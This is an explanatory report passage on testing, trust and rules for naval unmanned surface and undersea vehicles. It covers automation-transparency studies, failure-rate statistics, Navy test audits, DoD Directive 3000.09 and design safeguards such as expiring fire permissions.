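Telling students the false-alarm rate raised their stated trust. The effect was medium-sized, with a partial eta squared of 0.06. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation that one factor explains once the others are set aside, and researchers usually call 0.01 small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. When the software raised more alarms, uninformed students became more willing to report a mine, although mines were no more common, while informed students hardly changed (partial eta squared of 0.08 for this difference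 between the groups). The information did not significantly improve students' ability to tell mines from harmless objects.

The software did not improve the students' accuracy. Once they had some practice, they classified 84% of the images correctly without it, compared with 81% and 82% with it. They were significantly worse at telling mines from clutter when the software had the higher false-alarm rate than when they worked unaided.

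The participants were novices, and trained sonar operators might notice more of the software's errors. A bigger limitation is that mines appeared in a much larger share of the images than in the earlier example of 10 mines among 2,000 harmless objects. In the experiment, 87% of alerts were real at the lower false-alarm setting and 79% at the higher one. In the earlier example, the same error rates would make only about 3% and 2% of alerts real. Operators could easily start ignoring alerts that are so rarely real, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Knocton and colleagues suggest studying what happens when operators learn the share of alerts that are real. That share would probably be more useful to operators than a false-alarm rate.

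### Do explanations and confidence labels help?

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions it displayed little more than how it weighed travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half it also displayed its calculations, so an attentive student could spot a missing or incorrect figure.

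| Measure | Brief explanation | Full explanation | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% | No significant effect |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 0.09 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Stated trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |

Full explanations improved students' decisions as well as their stated trust. The share of missions for which students chose the right vehicle rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%. They had chosen correctly 82% to 84% of the time in unaided practice, so the program helped little without a full explanation.

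Nearly all the improvement came from accepting good advice. Students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even when the error was on the screen. At sea, accepting wrong advice could do more harm than rejecting good advice, for example if the program recommends a route through mined water.

About half the students also saw a label stating that the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The labels were accurate, since the program was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% of the time when somewhat confident, but they made no overall difference to accuracy, trust or any other measure. They did not help students tell good advice from bad. Students were more willing to agree with the program when it was highly confident, whether it was right or wrong, accepting 91% of its correct advice (against 87% when it was somewhat confident) and rejecting 64%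 of its wrong advice (against 74%).

Other research on confidence displays is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow it blindly, but they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

The effect of explanations also seems to depend on what comes with them. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, used a similar task and found that more information made people faster and more trusting, but improved their decisions only when the program also recommended a vehicle. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* varied how often the program was right. Fuller explanations helped people reject bad advice from a less reliable program but not from a highly reliable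 one, perhaps because they had stopped looking closely. This is worrying for navies, which hope to buy very reliable vehicles.

A review of research on autonomous ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), likewise finds that explanations consistently improve understanding but don't always increase trust. It also finds that transparency doesn't always make people's trust match how reliable the system is.

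Few of these studies involve a real vessel. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five people took over control of the research vessel milliAmpere1 during a live trial in a sheltered harbour basin, and researchers interviewed them about workload, awareness and trust. A sample of five is enough to expose a confusing display, but far too small to measure how often operators would rely on the vessel when they shouldn't.

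### How much a clean test proves

However good the display, someone has to measure how often the vehicle fails. Suppose each trial has the same probability $p$ of failure, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through $n$ trials with no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

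Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a machine that runs continuously, hours of operation can replace trials if the failure rate is constant.

The T38 Devil Ray's voyage off California lasted 192 hours. Even if nothing failed and nobody helped the boat, that record would support only the claim that it fails less than about once every 64 hours. A boat that failed once every 64 hours would average three failures on a voyage that long, but would complete one in 20 such voyages without any. The T38's true failure rate may be far lower, but this voyage alone can't establish that.

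| Failure-free hours | Time at sea for one boat | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 8 days | One in 64 hours |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | One in 333 hours |
| 3,000 | 4 months | One in 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 3.4 years | One in 10,000 hours |

If one failure occurs during testing, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so testers would need roughly 4,700 hours to show a failure rate below one per 1,000 hours.

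They also have to decide before the test what counts as a failure. If an operator corrects the boat's course twice a day, the hours are evidence about the boat and its operator together, but only weak evidence about the boat alone. Task Force 59's 30,000 hours of safe running would be enough for the last row of the table if every hour had been free of failures. But the boats were not all alike, and calling the hours safe doesn't show how often something broke or a person stepped in.

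Many failures should be counted per encounter rather than per hour, because a boat can fail to avoid a ship only when it meets one. If the T38 had passed ten vessels safely, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 26% per encounter. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 safe encounters, which could take years in the open ocean but much less time in a busy strait. For mine detection, a UUV would have to find 59 dummy mines in a row to show a detection probability above 95%, and the result would apply only to that seabed and that kind of mine.

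### Calm water, repeated routes and new software

The calculation is valid only if the test resembles the mission. Suppose a USV fails once in 10,000 hours in calm water but once in 50 hours in rough seas. It has a 74% chance of completing a 3,000-hour test in calm water without a failure, and if it did, testers would conclude that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours. If it later spent a fifth of its time in rough seas, it would fail about once in 245 hours.

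Repeating a route also weakens the inference, because the trials are no longer independent. A boat that runs the same ten-hour circuit 300 times logs 3,000 hours, but it passes the same buoys and much the same traffic each time. If its software can't recognise a certain kind of fishing boat, and none work in that area, the fault won't show up in 300 circuits any more than in one. The hours are still good evidence about the engines and pumps, which wear out wherever the boat goes.

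Strictly speaking, a failure-free record also applies only to the software version that was running at the time. If a navy installed a new recognition model every six days, about as fast as Project AMMO can retrain one, a single vehicle could log at most 144 hours per version, enough to support a failure rate no better than one in 48 hours. Twenty vehicles running the same version continuously could together support a rate of one in 960 hours.

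Testers can keep some earlier test results after an update. A new recognition model doesn't change the hull, for example, so tests of the hull still hold. Testers can also run old sonar recordings through the new model to look for new mistakes. But they need a specific reason to think that an earlier result still applies, because a change in one program can affect others that depend on its output.

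### Simulation, staged trials, monitors and field records

No navy can spend 3,000 hours testing every version in every sea, so navies have to combine several kinds of evidence. The Naval Research Advisory Committee recommended this in 2012, after its panel met more than 80 experts in about four months. The committee wanted the Navy to test autonomous systems less against a list of specifications and more as it tests people, by whether they can complete a task in varying conditions.

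Comparing software with people is useful but has limits. An examiner who watches a young officer handle ten difficult crossings can expect reasonable behaviour in an eleventh, because people share a great deal of common sense. Software that handles the same ten crossings may still fail the next one because of, for example, a reflection on the water.

The committee also called the process "trust-based testing" and hoped it would help the fleet accept autonomous systems. Acceptance is a poor goal for a test, because a good test should reduce people's trust in a bad vehicle. Testers who are supposed to build confidence may be slow to look for conditions in which the vehicle would fail.

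Simulation is the cheapest way to test rare events. A computer can run thousands of crossings overnight, with fog, faulty radar and ships that break the COLREGs. The results are only as reliable as the simulation's match to real conditions at sea. If it makes small wooden boats too easy to detect on radar, 3,000 successful crossings will all share that error. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), an audit of how the US Navy tests its ships, describes one model that has cut the number of live tests by at least half, but the Navy needed decades of steady funding and a great deal of data to develop it.

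Staged trials limit the harm from errors in the simulation. The Naval Research Advisory Committee suggested starting with full human control and reducing it as the system proves reliable. A USV might first run with a safety crew aboard, then with a chase boat, then alone by day in open water. Testers should set the pass mark for each stage beforehand, or the programme will tend to advance on schedule whatever the results. The safety of each stage also depends on the controls that enforce it. In the towing accident of June 2025, for example, the autonomy software was supposed to be off.

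Runtime monitoring continues the checks during the mission. A separate program compares what the vehicle is doing with what it should be doing, and can stop it or call for help. On the Royal Majesty, a program that compared the measured water depth with the charted depth at the ship's supposed position might have raised an alarm many hours before the grounding.

A monitor can also shorten testing. Suppose a navy wants fewer than one uncontrolled failure in 1,000 hours. Showing this directly would take 3,000 failure-free hours. Testers could instead run the vehicle for 300 failure-free hours, which would show that it fails less than once in 100 hours. If they then caused 29 faults deliberately and the monitor caught them all, that would show that it catches at least 90% of faults. Together these results would support the same figure, though with 90% confidence instead of 95%. This method works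 only if the deliberate faults resemble real ones and no single broken sensor can give false data to both the vehicle and its monitor.

Field records show how a vehicle performs in weather, in traffic and against opponents that a test range lacks, but they are biased. Commanders tend to send a vehicle where they expect it to succeed, and the log doesn't include mines that the vehicle missed. The records become much more useful if crews log every mission, including the uneventful ones, with its hours, encounters, sea state, software version and human interventions. A navy needs the total number of missions, hours or encounters to calculate a failure rate.

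### How the US Navy tests its ships

The US Navy often struggles to produce this evidence even for crewed ships. GAO reviewed test plans for nine shipbuilding programmes, interviewed officials and visited three naval warfare centres. It focused mainly on operational testing, in which sailors use a vessel in realistic conditions.

GAO found that operational testing often comes too late to influence what the Navy buys. The Navy plans to have more than half of the Columbia-class submarines on contract by the time it expects to finish initial operational testing of the first one. Initial operational testing of the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford began in August 2022 and may not be complete until fiscal year 2027. Sailors may therefore not learn what a ship can and can't do until training, exercises or its first deployment.

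Some causes are practical. New ships are in demand for other work, bad weather cancels tests, and ranges have their own climate and environmental rules. Others are organisational. Navy test officials told GAO that under older practices a system could meet specifications written years earlier without meeting the fleet's needs. The Navy has since adopted a strategy that starts from the mission, but the Navy still finalises most requirements long before it builds the first ship. Officials also described shipping test data between sites on hard drives and losing some of it.

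One of the Navy's most important test assets, the former destroyer Paul F. Foster, is itself an unmanned vessel. It sails under remote control so that the Navy can fire at its defensive systems without endangering a crew. After nearly 50 years of service, the ship is in poor condition. Maintenance officials said that low-pressure water had made a hole in one of its tanks during washing. Operators have also repeatedly lost some control of the ship because of communication errors between the control console and the steering. An official said that the Navy plans to upgrade this system and has procedures for regaining control before the ship becomes a danger.

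GAO recommended that the Navy consistently include fleet representatives in test planning, decide how to replace what the test ship does, and plan investment in digital testing. The Navy rejected the first recommendation, partly accepted the second and accepted the third. The rejection is hard to defend, because fleet organisations, whose people need calibrated trust, told GAO that their absence from test planning left them poorly informed about test plans and results.

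The audit concerns shipbuilding in general, so its findings may not apply equally to USVs. A navy with 30 similar boats can spare one for testing more easily than it can spare a carrier. But a USV's software will probably change more often than a carrier's design, and each change requires more testing.

A study of unmanned aircraft might have filled part of the gap. The head of the US Navy requested the National Academies' *Enhancing Operational Effectiveness of U.S. Naval Forces in Highly Degraded Environments* (2022), which examined how naval forces could keep working when an enemy denies or degrades the data they need. The National Academies' *Terms of Reference (Phase 2)* (2022) required the committee to apply methods such as deep learning to one important operational case and recommend specific approaches. The full report is secret. The public version contains the terms of reference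 and the members' biographies but no findings, so it offers no evidence that these methods work under attack.

### Fielding vehicles before the evidence is complete

Supporters of early fielding argue that waiting also carries risks. Defense.info's *The Navy’s Science and Technology Board Fast-Tracks the Journey* quotes a Navy advisory board that considers unmanned systems urgent because they could provide fairly cheap deterrence or extra fighting power in a conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea. If the Navy tested a USV for as long as it has tested the carrier Ford, the boat's computers would be obsolete before the fleet received it.

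By using a boat, sailors also discover problems that a test range can't reveal, such as an antenna that ices up, alarms that can't be heard over the ship's engines, or poor handling of one kind of traffic. The Naval Research Advisory Committee wanted the fleet involved throughout development for this reason, and wanted operators to accept a system before the Navy declared it ready. An article published by CIMSEC, a maritime security group, credits the many international exercises of 2022 with giving navies more confidence in unmanned vessels. When a USV fails far from other people, no sailors die, though the navy may lose the boat.

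The objection is that navies can use a vehicle more widely than the evidence supports. An exercise can raise confidence without measuring a failure rate, and people may trust a vehicle because it behaves consistently in the easy conditions where they have seen it. Plans then start to depend on it. If a navy retires its crewed minehunters because the UUVs seem to work, it can't quickly bring them back when the UUVs miss mines on an unfamiliar seabed. Failures can also injure people who never agreed to take part in a trial, such as the crew of a passing fishing boat.

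The US Navy tested medium USVs at sea before ordering them, which is better than committing to half a class of submarines before testing. But it ordered 30 within four months of naming the companies that would take part in the tests. One vessel running continuously for those four months would log only about 3,000 hours. If it had no failures, that would support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 30 vessels at sea together would have a failure about every 33 hours.

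Fielding unmanned vehicles early is easiest to justify when a failure would have minor consequences and someone records enough to learn from it. Suitable early jobs include scouting in open water by day and surveying a seabed that a crewed ship will check again. Clearing a channel for tankers is harder to justify because the first sign of an error may be an explosion. A navy could start with the easier jobs and set in advance how many hours, encounters or dummy mines a vehicle must get through before it takes on a harder one. It would also need to be willing to move a vehicle back to easier work after a failure or a major software update, even if commanders had come to depend on it.

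## Rules on the use of force and what they require of the design

A USV that scouts well may eventually carry a weapon. A low failure rate is then not enough, because someone has to decide what the weapon may hit, and the boat may be out of contact when it finds a target. The main American rules on this are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy, not law. The law of war also applies and forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would harm them out of proportion to the military gain.

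### Who selects the target

The directive classes weapons by who selects the target, however simple or sophisticated the software is:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, time the shot and home in.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
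- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates these classes with a human in, out of and on the loop. "In the loop" only loosely describes semi-autonomous weapons, because they include homing missiles that nobody can recall but whose targets a person chose before launch. Losing the link therefore doesn't by itself make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous.

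A small difference in orders can determine whether a USV is semi-autonomous or autonomous. Under the directive, "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" counts as a specific group, but a general type of target does not. A USV ordered to sink the three missile boats that left harbour at dawn would remain semi-autonomous, but one ordered to sink any missile boat of that type would be autonomous, even if it attacked the same three boats.

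Supervision is harder to reconcile with a lost link. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene even when the system fails, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Most naturally read, this means that a USV that can receive a stop command only by satellite counts as supervised only if it stops firing when that link drops.

### What "appropriate" human judgement means

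Weapons in every class must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define the phrase. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. It adds that the standard requires broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control.

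Officials keep describing the directive as stricter than it is. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence official made much the same claim in June 2026, saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive includes an approval process for weapons that select their own targets. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

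A commander can still require human approval of every shot through the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. But these orders can change at short notice, so they cannot guarantee that a human will always be in the loop.

### One boat in six configurations

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions and cyber capabilities. Its purpose clause covers remotely operated armed platforms. The same patrol boat design can therefore fall inside or outside the directive, depending on its equipment and software.

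| Configuration | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and cameras only; the boat steers itself | Outside the directive | No |
| Gun that tracks a vessel the operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missile that homes in on a vessel the operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun that shoots down drones attacking the boat, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, under an exemption for defending unmanned vessels |
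| Weapon that finds and attacks vessels in an area, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The same weapon with no way to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

The first boat can cross an ocean and avoid ferries without falling under the directive, so it may have much better autonomy than the others. The third and fifth boats could differ only in their software. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode meant for selecting targets themselves, so an update that added such a mode would trigger a review even if the hull and missile stayed the same.

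The exemption in the fourth row covers only "materiel" targets. An incoming drone clearly qualifies. It is much less clear whether a speedboat with people aboard does, and such a boat is the more likely threat in a place like the Strait of Hormuz.

The directive's exclusion of unarmed boats makes sense for collisions, which other rules cover, but it leaves a gap. An unarmed USV might mislabel a trawler as a minelayer and pass the label to a destroyer, which fires, and the directive would not cover the USV that made the mistake. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing such gaps by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets, including software that commands other machines. The existing definition may already cover such software. If software ashore picks a vessel and sends a USV to attack it, no operator has selected the target, so the combination can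 hardly be semi-autonomous. Saying so explicitly would still help, because a programme office that buys only the boat could otherwise argue that the boat just follows orders.

### Testing and senior review

The testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. After initial operational testing, the rules require checks that further software changes have not degraded critical safety features.

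An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

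Frequent software updates complicate this. Project AMMO can retrain a mine-recognition model in about six days, and a similar pipeline could serve an armed USV. The directive requires a new senior review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it beyond what officials approved. A model that recognises the same missile boats more reliably in fog would probably need only testing, while one that added a new kind of vessel to the target list would probably need a new review. Many updates would fall between the two, and the programme office has an incentive to call them minor. Slow updates are also dangerous, and the directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

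The public knows little about how well the review works. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that, before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. The Pentagon also stayed quiet about its reviews after the revision, DefenseScoop (2023) reported. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* now requires notice to lawmakers of each waiver. Congress also requires an annual report on approved and deployed weapons until the end of 2029. The notices and reports go to lawmakers and may not reach the public.

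The directive also requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include being able to trace how a system works and switch it off. In an October 2026 GAO report, officials said that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

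### The update that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

There seems to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update. It was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for tighter definitions instead of a new framework. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, so lawmakers may know more than the public does. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to American policy.

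The memorandum hints at the direction. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and emphasises the chain of command and the accountability of commanders, but does not mention human judgement over the use of force. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action when needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a submerged UUV that is out of acoustic range, so a strict version of this rule would demand more of an armed UUV than the 2023 directive does.

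Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on. For a USV, this would rule out an off switch that only the manufacturer controls. It might not cover a satellite company's ability to cut the vessel's link, which could have the same effect.

Senator Ruben Gallego worries that the Pentagon will weaken its reviews to meet the deadline. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting civilians so that the host country would expel American forces. The second risk matters particularly to navies, whose boats operate near allied ports and merchant ships. Horowitz was less concerned about the update and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should put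 the central role of human judgement into law.

### The Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do that in its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027, which it completed on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft repeats the phrase about appropriate judgement and adds that operators must be able to supervise a system and intervene or terminate its action. The system must also have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how it selected targets.

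The draft would also write the senior review into law and create a store of reports on failures and near misses. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on keeping human authority over lethal force. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, would have to check that the weapons worked as expected, although the administration had asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two thirds.

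These requirements are much easier to turn into a design than the word "appropriate", but, as NOTUS pointed out, they don't specify how much judgement is enough. They also suit some vehicles poorly. Manual control of a USV needs a working link, and for a submerged UUV it is impossible at most distances. Lawmakers would have to say whether people must supervise the vehicle continuously or may instead set limits beforehand at which it stops.

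The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and it probably had not become law by the end of November. The draft also called for a new robotics command, and in the 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon still allowed that Congress might not pass legislation for one. This evidence is indirect, since lawmakers could have dropped the command and kept the weapons rules.

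### Britain, NATO and the UN talks

Britain's standard, "appropriate human oversight", comes from a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. "Oversight" suggests watching over a weapon as it works, while "judgment", the American term, can more easily refer to a decision made before launch. But "appropriate" is equally flexible in both countries' policies, so the difference may be small in practice.

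NATO's 2021 strategy on AI lists six principles, including lawfulness, accountability and governability (people's ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off). The principles cover military AI in general and don't specify when a weapon may fire. An allied task group could therefore include two similar armed USVs under different national rules. Before the link fails, its commander would need to know which may act alone.

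Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons, and a formal group of experts took over the talks in 2017. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the group had considered both political declarations and binding rules. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations wanted a ban, which the United States did not support. The group works by consensus, so a few opponents can block an agreement. The United States had promoted a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. Navies therefore had no treaty specific to autonomous weapons to follow, although the ordinary law of war still applied.

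### Can people exercise judgement before launch?

The American position implies that people can exercise judgement before launch by limiting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Supporters add that software could make attacks more accurate. The Congressional Research Service reports that another US paper made this argument in 2018.

Critics reply that such flexible wording cannot secure real control. The Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants national law with prohibitions, open reviews and few waivers. It also points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. Many campaigners want a legal requirement for "meaningful human control" over each attack. They also have moral objections to letting a machine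 decide to kill, which would remain even if the wording were precise.

A vehicle that loses contact after launch is a good test of both positions. Suppose an operator orders a USV to attack one particular vessel in the Gulf, and the link fails. The target can travel at 20 knots in any direction. If $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the time since the last sighting and $\rho$ is the number of ships per square kilometre, the number of ships among which the USV must find its target is roughly

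$$N \approx \rho\,\pi\,(vt)^2$$

With about 8,000 ships in a Gulf of roughly 250,000 square kilometres, there is one ship for every 31 square kilometres. The last column assumes that the software mistakes 1% of the other ships for the target.

| Time since the last sighting | Distance the target could have gone | Ships in that area | Ships mistaken for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 km | 4 | 0.04 |
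| 1 hour | 37 km | 140 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 111 km | 1,200 | 12 |

These numbers are rough because ships cluster along routes and part of the largest circle would be land, but the number of possible mistakes grows with the square of the time. The operator's choice of target means a great deal after ten minutes but fairly little after three hours, even though the USV is nominally still pursuing the vessel the operator selected.

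If the operator chose a fixed target, such as a naval pier, the USV still has the same target three hours later, so a live link would mostly add the ability to cancel. Cancelling can matter a lot if a ceasefire begins or a hospital ship docks, but a short time limit would reduce the risk of attacking after such a change, without needing a link.

The other extreme is a USV that spends a week attacking any vessel of a certain type. Before launch, people can judge the type, the area and the general risk, but not whether a particular vessel will be surrendering, carrying prisoners or under tow by a civilian tug when the USV finds it.

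Judgement before launch therefore works well for fixed targets and short attacks but badly for long hunts. A strict requirement for live control would prevent long hunts, but it would also ban attacks on piers with weapons that nobody can recall, and navies have made such attacks with missiles for decades. The critics have a stronger case against the directive's wording. The directive sets no limit on area or duration and requires only that an engagement match what the commander and operator intended. A USV could therefore satisfy that clause while hunting across the whole Gulf for a week, if that was what they intended. The senior review and the lawyers might still stop it, but the public might not learn how they decided.

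### Naval mines as a precedent

For well over a century, navies have used weapons that nobody controls once they are deployed. A person decides where to lay a naval mine, which then explodes when a ship touches it or comes close enough to trigger its sensors. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly argue that a USV able to tell a warship from a tanker would be more discriminating than a contact mine.

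But states accepted mines only with conditions. Under the 1907 Hague convention on contact mines, a drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless if it breaks loose, and a torpedo if it misses. States that lay anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger area as soon as military needs allow.

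These rules are about losing contact, and designers could adapt most of them to armed USVs. The one-hour limit would need to be shorter, because a boat at 20 knots travels 37 kilometres in an hour, while a mine drifting at one knot travels less than two.

Mines also show how outdated a decision made before launch can become. Whoever laid the mines that US forces cleared from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 could not have known which ships would pass months later.

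The directive excludes mines but its glossary doesn't define them, which creates another gap. A UUV that waits on the seabed and attacks passing submarines behaves much like a mine. If the Navy classed it as one, the vehicle would avoid the senior review, even though its software would select targets in the way the review is meant to examine. Its mobility is a good reason to class it as an autonomous weapon.

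### From rules to design features

Most of these requirements correspond to features that engineers can build and test. The directive sets the goals and lets the services choose how to meet them, so the Pentagon does not require the specific features below, but they are reasonable ways to meet the rules.

| Requirement | Design feature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects the target | Separate authority for steering and for weapons; approval tied to one contact | The software may lose the contact and pick up another |
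| The engagement stays within the intended time and area | Limits of area and time; permission that expires | Depends on an accurate position and clock |
| An operator can stop it | Abort command | Needs a link |
| It stops or asks if it cannot comply | Weapon locks by default when the link drops | An enemy can stop attacks by jamming |
| Operators know what the system will do | Display of mode, permissions and time remaining | People may not look |
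| Unauthorised people cannot interfere | Encrypted and authenticated commands | Someone could steal the keys |
| Others can examine the decision later | Record of sensor data, software version, approvals and actions | The record may sink with the boat |

The most basic design feature is the separation of authority to steer from authority to fire. A USV needs wide freedom to steer, since it may have only seconds to avoid a collision. If the same program can also fire, a navigation fault could lead to an attack. A separate weapons controller can block firing without a valid permission, whatever commands the rest of the software sends. The towing accident of June 2025, in which a single mistaken message unlocked the boat's autonomy, is a good argument for making that controller physically separate.

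An approval should name one contact and state which weapon the boat may use, where and until when. If the tracking software loses the contact, the approval should lapse, because the vessel it picks up afterwards may be a different one.

A permission to attack that expires after a few minutes is more dependable than an abort command, because it ends without any message having to reach the boat. An abort command is least likely to arrive when an enemy is jamming the link. However, short permissions demand more of the operator's attention. An operator with ten boats and five-minute permissions would have to renew one every 30 seconds, which leaves too little time to judge each case. It is therefore better to give permission only for a specific attack than to keep every boat authorised all the time.

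A vehicle can stay within a permitted area only as accurately as it can estimate its position. If a submerged UUV's estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, it could be wrong by 500 metres after 50 km, so the UUV's programmed limits should lie at least that far inside the true boundary. An enemy can also feed a USV false GPS signals, so a USV should lock its weapons when its position sources disagree, even if its estimate is still reliable enough to steer home.

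No design feature helps once a munition is in flight and cannot receive messages, so designers should measure the time limit to the expected impact rather than to the launch.

Records are most useful if the boat sends them before it attacks, especially if the boat is the weapon and will explode. Even a slow link can carry a short message with the target's position, the approval number and the software's confidence, but the full sensor data would need a much faster one. Without that data, investigators could learn who approved an attack but not whether the sensor image justified it.

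### One patrol, unarmed and armed

Suppose a 12-metre USV spends 12 hours patrolling a 20 km by 10 km area outside a port, looking for small craft that might be laying mines. On the first night it carries only radar and cameras, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply.

With a good link, the boat sends live video and an operator can direct it towards anything suspicious. With a weak link of 5,000 bits per second, it sends contact reports and a few small images. With no link, it can keep searching and store what it finds until its lost-link plan sends it home. The worst likely results are a collision, a missed minelayer or the loss of the boat.

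On the second night, the same boat carries a missile to use against vessels and a gun to defend against drones. Its steering software is unchanged. The table shows a cautious set of rules for this patrol.

| Function | Good link | Weak link | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer and avoid collisions | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Search and record | Continues, with live video | Continues, with short reports | Continues, storing the data |
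| Follow a suspicious vessel | Continues under supervision | Continues inside the box | Stops; the boat keeps its distance |
| Shoot down an attacking drone | May act by itself while an operator watches | Only if a stop command would arrive in time | Stops |
| Attack a vessel | Only after approval of that vessel | Only if the operator gets a clear image and the boat keeps tracking the vessel | No new attacks |

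A weak communications link is the hardest case because a 50 kB image takes 80 seconds to arrive, and a speedboat at 30 knots covers 1.2 km in that time. The operator is judging an old image, so the approval is safe only if the USV has tracked the same boat without a break. If two speedboats have crossed paths in the meantime, the USV should send a new image and request approval again. If the operator can't tell a minelayer from a fishing boat in the image, the operator should refuse approval, even if the link is good enough to transmit it.

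Suppose the operator approves an attack at 02:08, with permission until 02:13, and the link fails at 02:10. Under the directive the USV could still fire at 02:12, because a person selected the target and the attack is within the limits. The navy could have the USV cancel every permission as soon as the link drops. That would protect a vessel that surrendered at 02:11, but it would also let an enemy escape any attack by switching on a jammer. Commanders have to choose between these rules before the patrol, and near a busy port it is probably better to cancel permissions when the link drops.

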